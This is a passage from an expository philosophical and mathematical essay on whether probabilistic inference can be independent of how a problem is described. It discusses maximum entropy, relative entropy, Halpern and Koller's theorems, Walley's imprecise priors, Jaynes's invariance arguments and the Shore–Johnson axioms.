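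In his example, the probability of life on Mars is constrained to be at most 0.9. With the single proposition "there is life", maximum entropy gives life a probability of 0.5. If we replace the proposition with "there is plant life or there is animal life", three of the four states include life, and maximum entropy gives 0.75. Jaeger's modified version gives 0.5 both times, because in both descriptions the constraint only concerns the two groups "life" and "no life".

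The modified procedure is less precise, leaving the probability of plant life anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Tiny changes in a constraint can also cause large changes in the conclusions. The constraint "at most 0.9999" gives life a probability of 0.5, whereas "at most 1", which excludes nothing, leaves every probability from 0 to 1 open. Jaeger defends this sensitivity by arguing that a constraint both sets a numerical limit and introduces an event as a concept that the state space has to include.

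But the same mechanism lets constraints that rule out very little change the answer substantially. Suppose we add that "only plant life", "only animal life" and "both" each have probability at most 0.99. The coarsest grouping now has four groups, and the probability of life rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The modified procedure no longer depends on how we list the states, but it depends heavily on which events appear in the constraints.

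### Salmon and Paris

Wesley Salmon had proposed a similar requirement in 1961, in work on induction. He wanted to justify the straight rule, which takes the proportion found in a sample as the estimate of the long-run frequency (Hacking 1965, *Salmon's Vindication*). Salmon's teacher Hans Reichenbach had argued that the rule must eventually find the right frequency if there is one. But so must infinitely many other rules, such as those that add a correction to the observed proportion that shrinks as observations accumulate.

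Salmon hoped to eliminate these rivals with a criterion of *linguistic invariance*, which requires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, that inferences do not depend on the language used to express the evidence. Suppose that six of ten objects drawn from the bag are red, and that a rival rule adds one imaginary observation to each category. With the categories red and not red, its estimate of the frequency of red is 7/12, or 0.583. With red, blue and green, its estimate is 7/13, or 0.538. The straight rule gives 0.6 in both cases.

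Halpern and Koller report that the philosopher Stephen Barker, commenting on Salmon's 1961 paper, pointed out that the straight rule violates the criterion too. Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue" shows how this can happen. An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the straight rule gives both properties a long-run frequency of 1. But no emerald first examined after the date can be both.

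In reply, Salmon (1963), in *On Vindicating Induction*, restricted the predicates that the rule may use and offered a solution to Goodman's paradox. Hacking then showed that the straight rule also needs a symmetry condition, under which the order of the observations doesn't matter. Salmon thought that probabilities must rest on observed frequencies, so for him this condition was a factual assumption about the population, which a justification of induction could not take for granted. Halpern and Koller's theorems imply that his revised method is not representation independent in their sense.

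Jeff Paris came closer to the later results in 1994, when he formulated a principle of *atomicity* for procedures that return a single distribution. It requires answers to stay the same when we replace a basic proposition with a compound one from a new vocabulary, such as "life" with "plant life or animal life". Paris proved that no single-valued procedure satisfies atomicity. Halpern and Koller describe his argument as similar in spirit to theirs but much simpler, because a single-valued procedure always gives an exact probability, as in the first version of the colour argument. Their own proofs must also cover procedures that return sets of distributions, which can avoid contradiction by leaving probabilities inexact.

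### Is a vocabulary evidence?

We could respond to these theorems by denying that dependence on the description is a fault. Jaeger reports that Paris and Alena Vencovská took this view in 1997. They argued that atomicity was never a reasonable principle, because whether someone uses one proposition or two is information that may properly influence the conclusion. Halpern and Koller give this view qualified support. They suggest that a representation encodes its designer's biases, and note that machine learning researchers have long accepted that learning from evidence requires some bias.

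This is sometimes plausible. If a field guide to trees distinguishes twelve kinds of willow and puts everything else under "other", its author probably expected readers to see a lot of willows.

Halpern and Koller also give a case against treating vocabulary as evidence. One agent has sensors for temperature and motion, and another has sensors for colour and distance. Neither has made any observations, and both can talk about the distance to a tree. If vocabulary counts as evidence, they may reach different conclusions about that distance. They would also have to change their conclusions if they swapped sensors, although neither has seen anything new. Halpern and Koller find this unreasonable.

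Under maximum entropy, adding a thermometer to an agent's sensors doesn't change its probabilities for distance, because the thermometer adds an unrelated distinction to every state. The probabilities can change when sensors divide distance itself differently. An agent whose sensor reports "near" or "far" gives "near" a probability of 1/2, while an agent whose sensor divides the same "far" into "middling" and "distant" gives "near" a probability of 1/3.

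The field guide is evidence because we know something about why its author drew those distinctions. A reader who found the same guide in a second-hand shop on another continent would have no reason to expect willows. Maximum entropy would assign "willow" a probability of 12/13 in both cases, because it only counts the categories. So even when a vocabulary is evidence, the number of states is a poor measure of how strong that evidence is. We could instead put what we know about the author's reasons in the prior or in a constraint, where others can examine it.

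*Not Enough There There* (Titelbaum 2010) raises a more general difficulty, which does not depend on numerical probabilities. Titelbaum proves that if evidence can objectively favour one hypothesis over another even when logic alone doesn't decide between them, the favouring relation must treat some properties differently from others. Given two hypotheses and a body of evidence with no special logical relations between them, he constructs a language in which exchanging some of the predicates turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence equivalent to what it was. Anyone who treats all predicates alike therefore has no basis for favouring either hypothesis.

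Titelbaum then asks how we could find out which properties deserve special treatment. Our evidence doesn't entail the answer, so we would have to judge which answer it favours, and that would already require knowing which properties are special. He concludes that, beyond entailment, what the evidence favours is usually relative to features of the person reasoning.

This makes it harder to claim that a vocabulary is a source of objective information, because some properties have to be treated as special before any evidence is considered. Someone who uses relative entropy minimisation to revise existing opinions can easily accept Titelbaum's conclusion, since their prior already expresses their personal starting point. The conclusion is a serious problem for a program meant to derive its results from the constraints alone.

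### Are the permitted translations too permissive?

The theorems require invariance under every faithful embedding, and some faithful embeddings are strange. Halpern and Koller themselves give an example, using a language in which names refer to objects. One vocabulary has the property Q and the name d, and the other adds a hundred names, c₁ to c₁₀₀. The embedding translates "x has Q" as "x has Q, and so do c₁ to c₁₀₀".

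The constraint "something has Q" translates to "something has Q, and the objects named c₁ to c₁₀₀ all have Q". All hundred names might refer to the same object, so logically we still learn only that at least one object has Q. The embedding is faithful, and a representation-independent procedure must give the same probability that d has Q under the original constraint and its translation.

That seems wrong, particularly if there are few objects. Suppose that there are two objects, each of which has Q with probability 1/2, and that every name is equally likely to refer to either, all independently. Given that something has Q, the probability that d has it is 2/3. If a hundred names have all turned out to refer to objects with Q, then both objects almost certainly have it, and so d almost certainly does too. Many systems assume that different names refer to different objects. In those systems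 the translation is even more informative, because it implies that at least a hundred objects have Q.

So a faithful embedding can add probabilistic information without adding logical information. This weakens the case for representation independence as Halpern and Koller define it, but they doubt that a better definition would avoid the impossibility results. They report that their proof methods worked against all the many definitions they tried, and that the colour argument uses only natural translations, which any reasonable definition would have to allow.

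Their reply is convincing about refinement, but less so about renaming. Replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" preserves its meaning, but replacing it with "red" does not, and the colour argument needs both replacements. Halpern and Koller say that we may accept refining "colourful" into three colours but not turning "red" into "sparrow". Anyone who accepts only the first kind of translation has to say which translations are reasonable, and an inference procedure can then be invariant under those translations without being invariant under all the others.

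## How much invariance can the choice of priors secure?

A fully representation-independent inference procedure can draw almost no conclusions, but we can require invariance under only some translations. If two priors correspond under an embedding, they still correspond after every update by relative entropy minimisation, so invariance depends on the choice of priors. Halpern and Koller derive from this an exact condition for invariance and a method for constructing inference procedures.

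### When two sets of priors correspond

A prior function may assign several priors to each state space, so we need to define correspondence for sets of distributions. A set of distributions on a coarse space and a set on a finer one correspond under an embedding if every distribution in either set corresponds to one in the other.

Suppose the coarse set contains two distributions, which give "colourful" the probabilities 0.6 and 0.7. A corresponding set on the states red, blue, green and colourless needs at least one distribution whose probabilities for red, blue and green add up to 0.6, at least one where they add up to 0.7, and none with any other total. If it also contained the uniform distribution, whose total is 0.75, "colourful has probability at most 0.7" would hold throughout the coarse set but not the fine one. If it had no distribution with total 0.7, "the probability of colourful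 is not 0.7" would hold throughout the fine set but not the coarse one.

In general, two sets of distributions correspond if and only if they support the same conclusions. If a distribution in the first set has no partner in the second, then the statement that the coarse states do not have exactly that distribution's probabilities holds throughout the second set but not the first. This argument requires finitely many states. On the natural numbers, no finite combination of statements about probabilities can distinguish the set of all distributions from the same set with one member removed.

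For finite state spaces, the theorem shows that the procedure built on a prior function is invariant under a faithful embedding if and only if the sets of priors the function assigns to the two spaces correspond.

For the "if" part, suppose that the two sets of priors correspond, and that we update the priors in one set under a constraint and those in the other under its translation. Each prior has a partner in the other set, and partners give corresponding results, so the two sets of results correspond and support the same conclusions. For the "only if" part, consider the case with no constraint. The rule then leaves every prior unchanged, so the results are the sets of priors themselves. Invariance requires these sets to support the same conclusions, so they must correspond.

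So we can establish invariance under every constraint by examining only the priors. For maximum entropy, which has one prior for each space, the theorem gives the condition found earlier, that the embedding must split every state into the same number of parts.

### Choosing the translations first

To use the theorem, we first decide which embeddings count as reasonable changes of description. We then start with some priors and add their counterparts until the sets of priors correspond under all of those embeddings. Halpern and Koller call this closing off the priors.

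Suppose we start with the uniform priors on both spaces and accept only the translation of "colourful" as "red, blue or green". The coarse prior gives "colourful" 1/2 and the fine one gives it 3/4. To make the two sets of priors correspond, we add a coarse prior that gives it 3/4, and a fine prior that gives 1/6 to each colour and 1/2 to colourless. If we learn that "colourful" has probability at least 0.7, the priors that gave it 1/2 move to 0.7, and the others stay at 0.75. In either description, we conclude that the probability is between 0.7 and 0.75, whereas the constraint alone entails only that it is at least 0.7.

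We could have divided the added 1/2 among the colours differently without affecting this agreement, because the coarse description doesn't assign a probability to red. The division does affect the probability of red under the fine description, so the recipe doesn't determine a unique set of priors.

The process keeps adding priors if we also accept the translations used in the colour argument, which turn "colourful" into "red", "blue" or "green" alone. Let m be the probability that some coarse prior gives "colourful". Its fine partner gives the three colours m in total, so at least one colour gets m/3 or less. When we translate "colourful" as that colour, the coarse set must contain a prior that gives "colourful" the same small probability. Repeating the argument gives probabilities of at most m/9, then m/27, and so on towards 0. If we also allow "colourful" to become "colourless", the set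 must contain priors that give "colourful" a probability close to 1, and we can no longer conclude anything useful about it.

Halpern and Koller write that invariance under all faithful embeddings requires the set to include every non-extreme prior, which is slightly too strong. The non-extreme priors whose probabilities are all rational also correspond under every faithful embedding, because sums of rational numbers are rational. But these priors come arbitrarily close to all the others, so they give the same upper and lower bounds.

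### Keeping unconnected matters independent

We can also start with a pattern of reasoning we want to keep and ask how much invariance it allows. Halpern and Koller's example is default independence, which no fully representation-independent procedure can have.

Suppose each state combines answers to separate questions, such as what tomorrow's weather will be and how a bent coin will land. Each question is a *component*. A *product distribution* makes the components independent, so the probability of a combination is the product of the probabilities of its answers. The set of priors consists of all product distributions. It includes every opinion about the weather and every opinion about the coin, but no opinion that makes one depend on the other.

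If each constraint concerns only one component, the components stay independent after the update. To see why, take a product prior q₁ × q₂ and a candidate p whose distributions over the two components are p₁ and p₂. Splitting the logarithm gives

D(p‖q₁ × q₂) = D(p‖p₁ × p₂) + D(p₁‖q₁) + D(p₂‖q₂).

The constraints restrict only p₁ and p₂. Whatever these are, we can make the first term zero by choosing p = p₁ × p₂, so the closest distribution is a product. Conversely, every product distribution that satisfies the constraints is one of the priors, and the rule leaves it unchanged. The rule therefore yields exactly the product distributions that satisfy the constraints.

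For example, if rain has probability 0.6 and heads has probability 0.3, the procedure gives rain and heads together a probability of 0.18. The two given probabilities entail only that this probability is between 0 and 0.3.

The procedure is invariant under *product embeddings*, which translate each component separately. For example, we might divide rain into drizzle and downpour and leave the coin alone. We can turn any coarse product prior into a fine one by dividing the probability of rain between drizzle and downpour in any way and keeping the coin independent. Conversely, adding the probabilities of drizzle and downpour in a fine product prior gives a coarse product prior. The coarse and fine sets of priors therefore correspond, so the theorem guarantees invariance. The procedure is also invariant under *permutation embeddings*, which only change the order of the components.

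Invariance fails when a translation moves propositions from two components into one. Suppose the weather component also records whether it is windy, and we translate "heads" as "windy" but leave "rain" unchanged. The priors for the weather include distributions in which wind and rain always occur together, and none of the priors that make heads and rain independent correspond to these. If heads has probability 0.3 and rain 0.6, the probability of both is 0.18, but the translated information allows the probability of wind and rain together to be anywhere from 0 to 0.3.

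### A constraint that links the components

Default independence can also fail when no translation is involved. Let p and q be two propositions in separate components, with a uniform prior, and suppose we learn that "p or q" has probability 0.9. This constraint fixes the total probability of the three states in which "p or q" is true. Minimising relative entropy keeps those states equally probable, so each gets 0.3, and the state in which both propositions are false gets 0.1. Each proposition then has probability 0.6, but their conjunction has probability 0.3 instead of the 0.36 that independence would require.

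The table shows what happens with other product priors that treat p and q alike.

| Prior probability of each | New probability of each | New probability of both | Value if they were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.047 | 0.224 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.360 |
| 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| 0.9 | 0.818 | 0.736 | 0.669 |

The propositions p and q stay independent only if the prior already gave "p or q" probability 0.9, as in the third row. They become negatively related if that prior probability was lower and positively related if it was higher.

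With the full set of product priors, this single constraint removes nearly all the benefit of default independence. Let the new probabilities of "both", "p only" and "q only" be any three positive numbers x, y and z that add up to 0.9. The product prior with odds of x to z for p and x to y for q leads to exactly these numbers. So the procedure excludes almost nothing that the constraint allows, and the conjunction can have any probability from 0 to just under 0.9.

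### What a larger set of priors costs

The next table compares three sets of priors for p and q.

| Priors | Invariant under | p, with no information | Both, if p has 0.6 and q has 0.3 | Both, if "p or q" has 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform only | Embeddings that split all states equally | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| All products | Product and permutation embeddings | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.18 | Anything from 0 to just under 0.9 |
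| All non-extreme | All faithful embeddings | Strictly between 0 and 1 | Strictly between 0 and 0.3 | Strictly between 0 and 0.9 |

If we use all the product priors, we can say how p and q are related, but nothing about p itself. Halpern and Koller present the theorem as a way to control the trade-off between invariance and the strength of the conclusions.

Adding priors does not always increase invariance. Suppose a single component, colour, has the states red, blue, green and colourless. We could record these as two yes-or-no answers, "Is it red or blue?" and "Is it red or green?". Red is yes to both, blue is yes and no, green is no and yes, and colourless is no to both. This only renames the states, so it does not affect maximum entropy, but it does change the result of using the set of all products, which now makes the two answers independent. If "red or blue" has probability 0.6 and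 "red or green" has 0.3, red now has probability exactly 0.18, whereas with one component it could have any probability from 0 to 0.3.

Large sets of priors can also prevent learning. If the components are a hundred tosses of the same coin and the set contains every product prior, the probability of heads on the last toss can be anything from 0 to 1 whatever happened in the others, even if all 99 landed heads.

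### Sets of priors that can learn

In 1996 the statistician Walley proposed a set of priors for this kind of problem, based on the principle that inferences from observations should not depend on the list of possible outcomes. His example is a bag of marbles whose contents are unknown, so nobody can list the possible colours in advance.

Each of Walley's priors is a *Dirichlet* distribution over the possible proportions of colours in the bag. It acts like s imaginary draws divided among the colours. Walley fixes s and includes every possible division. After n real draws, k of them red, the probability that the next marble is red is (k + st)/(n + s), where t is the share of imaginary draws that were red. Since t can be anything between 0 and 1, the probability ranges from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

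In a tutorial for a summer school on imprecise probabilities, SIPTA (2006) repeats Walley's sequence of draws: blue, green, blue, blue, green, red. The table compares his answers for red with those from a single uniform prior over the proportions, which adds one imaginary draw for each listed colour.

| Method | Listing red and not red | Listing red, blue and green |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior over proportions | 0.250 | 0.222 |
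| Walley, s = 1 | 0.143 to 0.286 | 0.143 to 0.286 |
| Walley, s = 2 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.125 to 0.375 |

This does not conflict with the theorem that representation-independent procedures conclude almost nothing from certainties, even though the six draws are certain, because Walley's invariance is narrower. It allows us to merge, split or rename colours, provided we do the same for every draw. Unlike the general theorem, it does not allow translations that exchange the next draw with an unrelated event.

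Even this narrower invariance rules out any definite probability before the first draw. De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur prove this in *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability* (2007) for predictions that also ignore the order of the draws. Their invariance implies that the lower bound for an event's probability depends only on how many marbles we have drawn and how often the event occurred. If we divide an event that has never occurred into two parts, the event and both parts therefore have the same lower bound, L. The bound for the whole must be at least the sum of the bounds for the parts, so L is at least 2L and must be 0. Before any draws, a similar argument applied to the opposite event gives an upper bound of 1.

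After the first draw, the only invariant rule that makes all the predictions definite sets the probability of each colour equal to its observed frequency. This is the straight rule, which Salmon tried to justify by linguistic invariance. His strategy works here because the permitted translations treat all draws alike, which excludes "grue".

The result is a weak reason to adopt the straight rule, though, because after one blue marble the rule gives every other colour probability 0. De Cooman and colleagues add that anyone whose opinions about the whole sequence fit these predictions must be certain that every marble will have the same colour. Once that person has drawn a blue marble and a green one, the predictions depend on an event they had considered practically impossible.

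At the other extreme, always answering "between 0 and 1" is also invariant, but it allows no learning from data. Walley's method gives the straight rule at s = 0 and approaches that answer as s grows without limit. de Cooman and colleagues conclude that learning requires a "leap of faith" beyond invariance and indifference to order. In Walley's model, that leap includes the choice of s. In the table, raising s from 1 to 2 makes the range for red 1.75 times as wide.

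### A single prior for equivalent problems

Anyone who wants a single prior has to restrict the allowed changes of description instead. Jaynes argued in 1968 that no prior can keep the same mathematical form under every change of parameter, and that we shouldn't want it to. He asked which changes turn a problem into another about which we have the same information, and reasoned that we should assign the same probabilities in both.

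For example, suppose that two people want to estimate how often a random event occurs, but their clocks run at different speeds. If neither knows anything about the time scale, both should use the same formula f for the density of the rate. A rate of r on one clock is cr on the other, and the two densities must describe the same opinion, so f(r) = c f(cr) for every c. Therefore f(r) must be proportional to 1/r. This density gives equal weight to rates of 1 to 2 per second and 60 to 120 per second, whereas a flat density would give the second range sixty times as much.

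The density 1/r has infinite total weight, so it isn't a probability distribution. Jaynes used such densities as the measure in his formula for continuous entropy. Maximising that entropy under constraints can then give a probability distribution, but it doesn't always. If we know only the expected value of the rate r, the formula gives a density proportional to exp(−br)/r for some positive b, and its total weight is still infinite because of the rates near zero.

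Jaynes treated an unknown probability of success, θ, in a similar way. He imagined a population whose members hold conflicting opinions about θ, and defined complete ignorance as the state in which giving everyone the same evidence leaves the distribution of opinions unchanged. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence multiplies everyone's odds, θ/(1 − θ), by the same factor. This is the clock problem with odds in place of rates, so the density of the odds is proportional to one over the odds. The density of θ is then proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)).

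This density, often called Haldane's prior, gives the observed frequency as the estimate. That looks bad for marbles, but Jaynes defended it with the example of an unlabelled jar in a chemistry laboratory. If one sample from the jar dissolves in water, we expect all the others to dissolve, while a uniform prior gives the next sample only a 2/3 probability of dissolving. He interpreted the uniform prior as the opinion of someone who has already seen one success and one failure. The right prior therefore depends on whether we know that both results are possible for the bag or the jar, which we cannot learn from symmetry.

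### Changing the probabilities instead of the states

Jaeger (2003), in *A Representation Theorem and Applications to Measure Selection and Noninformative Priors*, tries to identify the relevant transformations mathematically. His transformations multiply the probability of each state by a positive number, which can differ between states, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. In his example, some assistants count the buses, cars and bicycles entering a city, while others count the people travelling by each. If the average bus carries 10 people, the average car 1.5 and the average bicycle 1.01, multiplying the vehicle shares by these numbers and rescaling gives the shares of people.

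Jaeger considers transformations that multiply each state's probability by a positive constant and then rescale the results to sum to one. He proves that, for three or more states, these are the only one-to-one transformations of the set of distributions that keep zero probabilities at zero, keep positive ones positive, and turn mixtures of two distributions into mixtures of their images. Haldane's prior, extended to any number of states, is the only prior that all of them leave unchanged, apart from a constant factor. Jaeger considers this argument more robust than stories like Jaynes's, because someone could always invent another plausible story that leads to a different prior. But with two states, as for a coin, any continuous, increasing one-to-one transformation also meets his conditions, so they don't single out the transformations that lead to Haldane's prior.

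He then applies the idea to constraints. A method for choosing a distribution is *equivariant* if transforming the constraint transforms the answer in the same way. Suppose an assistant loses the count sheet and remembers only some inequalities. We should get the same estimate whether we convert the inequalities from vehicles to people before estimating or convert the estimate afterwards.

Maximum entropy fails this test. Suppose we know only that each type makes up at least 1% of the vehicles. Maximum entropy gives each type a third of the vehicles, which puts about 80% of the people on buses. If we first convert the constraint into one on shares of people, maximum entropy gives each type a third of the people.

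Converting the prior as well does not solve the problem for relative entropy minimisation. If the prior is one third for each type of vehicle and we learn that buses make up 0.2 of the vehicles, the rule gives cars and bicycles 0.4 each. If we convert the prior and the constraint to people, apply the rule and convert back, cars get 0.364 and bicycles 0.436. This doesn't contradict the theorem about corresponding priors, which concerns embeddings. An embedding leaves the probability of each event unchanged, but converting from vehicles to people does not, because the type of a randomly chosen vehicle and the type used by a randomly chosen traveller are different variables with different probabilities.

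When there is no constraint, an equivariant method has to make one state certain, because the set of all distributions stays the same under every one of these transformations and only answers of that kind do too. Jaeger therefore restricts his method to sets of distributions that leave room for variation in every direction and give every state a positive probability. For each such set, he finds the one transformation that moves its centre of mass, weighted by Haldane's prior, to the uniform distribution, and then applies the inverse to the uniform distribution to get the answer. He offers this as an illustration of how to build an equivariant method and doesn't claim that it is the best one.

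### Who decides which changes are reasonable?

Halpern and Koller leave the choice of priors to whoever builds the system. The vocabulary can help, for instance by sorting words into colours and birds and ruling out translations from one group to the other. Their example of product priors shows how much depends on such sorting, because their formal definition divides the states into as many components as the notation allows, and the same four colours can be one component or two. Someone has to know that "red or blue" and "red or green" belong to one component before the procedure can treat them properly.

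Jaynes thought that the statement of a problem could determine which invariances the prior should have. If the statement leaves the time scale unspecified, the solution must not depend on the time scale. This works well for an exercise on paper, where we can list everything we have been told, but it is harder to apply to a real measurement. A doctor who counts heartbeats knows roughly how fast hearts beat, even if nobody mentions it, so changing the time scale gives the doctor a different problem.

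Applying the mathematical criterion in Jaeger's theorem takes the same kind of judgement. He calls the choice of natural transformations a "sticky question", and we can't decide from a theorem about mixtures whether vehicles and people are interchangeable for the purpose at hand. A planner who allocates road space cares about vehicles and may have a well-founded prior for them. In that case there is no reason to treat all weightings of the three types alike.

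Each method needs information about the subject before it can determine which descriptions are equivalent. That information can be much easier to supply than a full prior. A person who has no idea what proportion of marbles is red may still be confident that splitting "blue" into light and dark should not affect what they infer about that proportion. The theorem on sets of priors lets them impose that requirement without accepting the other invariance requirements, and check which conclusions they lose.

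## Why use relative entropy rather than another measure of distance?

The invariance theorem relies on the way relative entropy splits across blocks of states. The same theorem holds for many other measures of closeness, so justifying the rule requires further reasons to prefer relative entropy.

### Invariance under refinement leaves many candidates

Some measures fail the test of refinement. Suppose that three states each have prior probability 1/3, and we learn that the third is impossible. If we minimise squared distance, Σ (p(x) − q(x))², the two remaining states share the lost 1/3 equally and get 1/2 each. Now split the first state into two halves with prior probability 1/6 each. Three states remain, and minimising squared distance adds 1/9 to each. The two halves now have a total probability of 5/9 instead of 1/2, although the split did not change the prior probability of any original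 state.

A family of measures that Csiszár introduced in 1963 avoids this problem. Take a strictly convex function f, meaning one whose graph curves upwards everywhere, with f(1) = 0. The *f-divergence* of p from q is

D_f(p‖q) = Σ q(x) f( p(x) / q(x) ).

The function t ln t gives relative entropy, and −ln t gives *reversed relative entropy*, D(q‖p), which has the prior as its first argument. Some philosophers prefer the reversed form for constraints on conditional probabilities.

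These measures pass the test because f is strictly convex. If a block of fine states has prior probabilities that add up to q(x) and new probabilities that add up to p(x), the average ratio of new to prior probability, weighted by the prior, is always p(x)/q(x). By strict convexity, the weighted average of f over these ratios is greater than f(p(x)/q(x)) unless all the ratios are equal. So the block contributes least when all its states change by the same factor, and it then contributes q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)), the same as the coarse state. The rest of the proof is the same as for relative entropy.

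*Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* contains a partial converse. Among rules that minimise a sum with one term for each state, those that always agree with conditioning are the ones that minimise an f-divergence. So agreement with conditioning doesn't determine which f-divergence to use either.

Minimising any f-divergence gives the same answer when the constraint fixes the probabilities of non-overlapping sets of outcomes, but different f-divergences give different answers for most other constraints. The table compares four of them on two problems. In the first, two independent propositions each have probability 1/2, and we learn that each has probability 0.8. In the second, an object is equally likely to weigh 1, 2 or 3 kg, and we learn that its expected weight is 2.5 kg.

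| Measure | f(t) | Probability that both propositions are true | Probability of 1 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 0.600 | 0.083 |
| Relative entropy | t ln t | 0.640 | 0.116 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | (√t − 1)² | 0.659 | 0.128 |
| Reversed relative entropy | −ln t | 0.671 | 0.137 |

Chi-squared can give probability zero to a state that nothing we learned excludes, which is an obvious defect. In the first problem, it does this to the state in which both propositions are false. If we learn that a die's expected score is 5, chi-squared gives the six faces probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, while relative entropy gives the one 0.021 and the two 0.039. The other three measures never rule out a state unnecessarily, so we need another way to choose between them.

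### Independence and updating in stages

Relative entropy is the only measure in the table that keeps the two propositions independent, giving them a joint probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Given the first proposition, the second has probability 0.839 under reversed relative entropy and 0.75 under chi-squared, rather than 0.8. The propositions were independent in the prior and the news included nothing about a connection between them, so the size and direction of these connections come from the choice of measure.

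The measures also differ when we learn facts one at a time. Suppose we first learn only that proposition A has probability 0.8. All four measures assign 0.4 to each state in which A is true and 0.1 to each of the others. We then learn that B also has probability 0.8, while the constraint on A still holds. Reversed relative entropy gives the conjunction of A and B a probability of 0.64 if we start from the intermediate distribution, but 0.671 if we apply both constraints to the original prior. Relative entropy gives 0.64 either way, because of the Pythagorean relation.

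Like relative entropy, squared distance obeys a Pythagorean relation, so it gives 0.6 by either route in this example. But its answer can change when we split a state. Splitting a state doesn't affect reversed relative entropy's answer, but updating in stages can.

Relative entropy has an advantage for someone who updates in stages. If the constraints are linear and each new one is added to the earlier ones, they can safely replace the prior with each new distribution. This doesn't matter to someone who always returns to the original prior with the full list of constraints. The result of minimising relative entropy can also depend on the order of updating when constraints are inequalities, or when adopting a later constraint means dropping an earlier one.

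### Axioms that lead to relative entropy

Shore and Johnson turned considerations of this kind into a proof, which they published as a journal article in 1980. They assumed that the right answer minimises some measure, and then asked what the measure must be like if equivalent ways of solving a problem are to agree. They had four axioms:

- *Uniqueness*: each problem has a single answer.
- *Invariance*: the answer does not depend on the coordinates we use.
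- *System independence*: if we have separate information about independent systems, we get the same answer whether we treat the systems separately or together.
- *Subset independence*: if we have separate information about separate groups of states, we get the same answer whether we work inside each group or with the whole distribution.

Uniqueness excludes measures for which several distributions can tie for the minimum. Subset independence requires the measure to be a sum of separate contributions from each state, or an integral for densities. Invariance then requires these contributions to depend on the ratio of new to prior probability, which gives an f-divergence. System independence selects the logarithm.

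Subset independence excludes more measures than the proof needs it to. Suppose that a red object weighs 1, 2 or 3 kg with equal prior probability, that an object has prior probability 0.5 of being red, and that we learn that red objects weigh 2.5 kg on average. We also learn what proportion of the objects are red, which shouldn't affect how weights are distributed among the red ones. Minimising relative entropy gives a red object a probability of 0.116 of weighing 1 kg, whatever the proportion. If we instead minimise the sum of relative entropy and its reverse, which is also an f-divergence, the probability is 0.135 when a tenth of the objects are red and 0.126 when nine tenths are. *Reformulation Invariance* shows that a requirement of this kind leaves only f-divergences based on powers of t or on logarithms, such as the four in the table.

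In 1983 Shore and Johnson published a correction concerning the discrete case. Invariance is a much weaker requirement there, because a change of coordinates on a finite set of states can only rename them. Renaming the states doesn't change the squared distance, but minimising it can give a different answer when we split a state. A proof for the discrete case therefore needs an assumption about splitting or grouping states as well as invariance under renaming.

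Csiszár (1991), in *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?*, approached the problem without assuming in advance that the rule minimises anything. He considered rules that select one vector from any set defined by linear constraints, and proved that some basic postulates hold exactly when the rule minimises a suitable function. When there is a prior guess, that function is a measure of distance from it. A further postulate restricts the measure to f-divergences, and a different one restricts it to *Bregman divergences*. A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function φ and adds up, over the states, the gap at p(x) between φ and its tangent at q(x):

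Σ [ φ(p(x)) − φ(q(x)) − φ′(q(x)) (p(x) − q(x)) ].

The Bregman divergence generated by φ(t) = t² is squared distance, and the one generated by φ(t) = t ln t is relative entropy. Bregman divergences allow updating in stages because they obey the Pythagorean relation under linear constraints. For probability distributions, imposing the postulates about refinement and updating in stages leaves only relative entropy, so someone who distrusts axioms about independence can reach it without them. Csiszár also derives it from a postulate of "composition consistency", which plays the part of system independence.

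Paris and Vencovská (1990), in *A note on the inevitability of maximum entropy*, similarly characterised maximum entropy as a method for answering questions from a list of probabilistic statements. Their principles require, for example, that renaming the propositions makes no difference, that irrelevant information has no effect, and that learning something we had already concluded changes nothing. Another principle requires that the method treats two matters as independent if the statements do not link them. Paris and Vencovská also do not assume that the method maximises anything. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, argued that a single principle of common sense characterises the method, in what he called a "rather narrow context".

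That context excludes the changes of description that cause trouble for maximum entropy. Paris showed that no single-valued procedure satisfies atomicity, so atomicity cannot be among the principles. Common sense about renaming and irrelevance therefore supports maximum entropy once we have fixed the propositions, but doesn't help us choose them.

### A weaker independence axiom

The axiom of system independence is decisive in Shore and Johnson's proof, and it is also the one critics dispute. As stated, the axiom is that it should not matter whether independent systems are treated separately or together. The proof requires that when two independent priors are each updated on their own constraint, the joint distribution is always the product of the results. S. N. Karbelkar and Uffink objected that this is stronger than the stated axiom, because having no information about a connection between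 the systems is different from having information that there is none.

A weaker version applies only when we know that the systems are independent. We then consider only joint distributions that are products, and require the joint calculation to agree with the separate ones. This axiom is much harder to reject, but it admits a whole family of measures, which we can write as

D_η(p‖q) = ( Σ p(x)^(η+1) q(x)^(−η) − 1 ) / ( η(η + 1) ).

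As η approaches 0, this becomes relative entropy, and as η approaches −1, it becomes reversed relative entropy. At η = −1/2 it is twice the squared Hellinger distance, and at η = 1 it is half of chi-squared. So the family includes all four measures in the table.

Every member satisfies the weaker axiom because a power of a product is the product of the powers. If p = p₁ × p₂ and q = q₁ × q₂, the sum in the formula is therefore the sum for the first system multiplied by the sum for the second. We can then optimise each factor separately and get the same result as if the other system did not exist.

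With a uniform prior, minimising D_η is the same as maximising the *Rényi entropy* of order α = η + 1, which is ln(Σ p(x)^α) / (1 − α). Maximising the *Tsallis entropy* of the same order selects the same distribution, because each entropy is an increasing function of the other. Physicists use the Tsallis entropy for some systems with long-range interactions. Uffink concluded that the proofs of uniqueness are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions, and that the Rényi family meets the reasonable part of the requirements.

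The objection has more force against a program that starts from a uniform prior than against a person revising opinions. A person whose prior makes two propositions independent already has an opinion about their connection, and has a reason to keep it if the news doesn't bear on it. The program's prior doesn't express an opinion. It makes the propositions independent only because of the convention of equal probabilities, so Uffink can fairly ask why the program should draw any conclusion about the connection.

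### The reply of Caticha and Giffin

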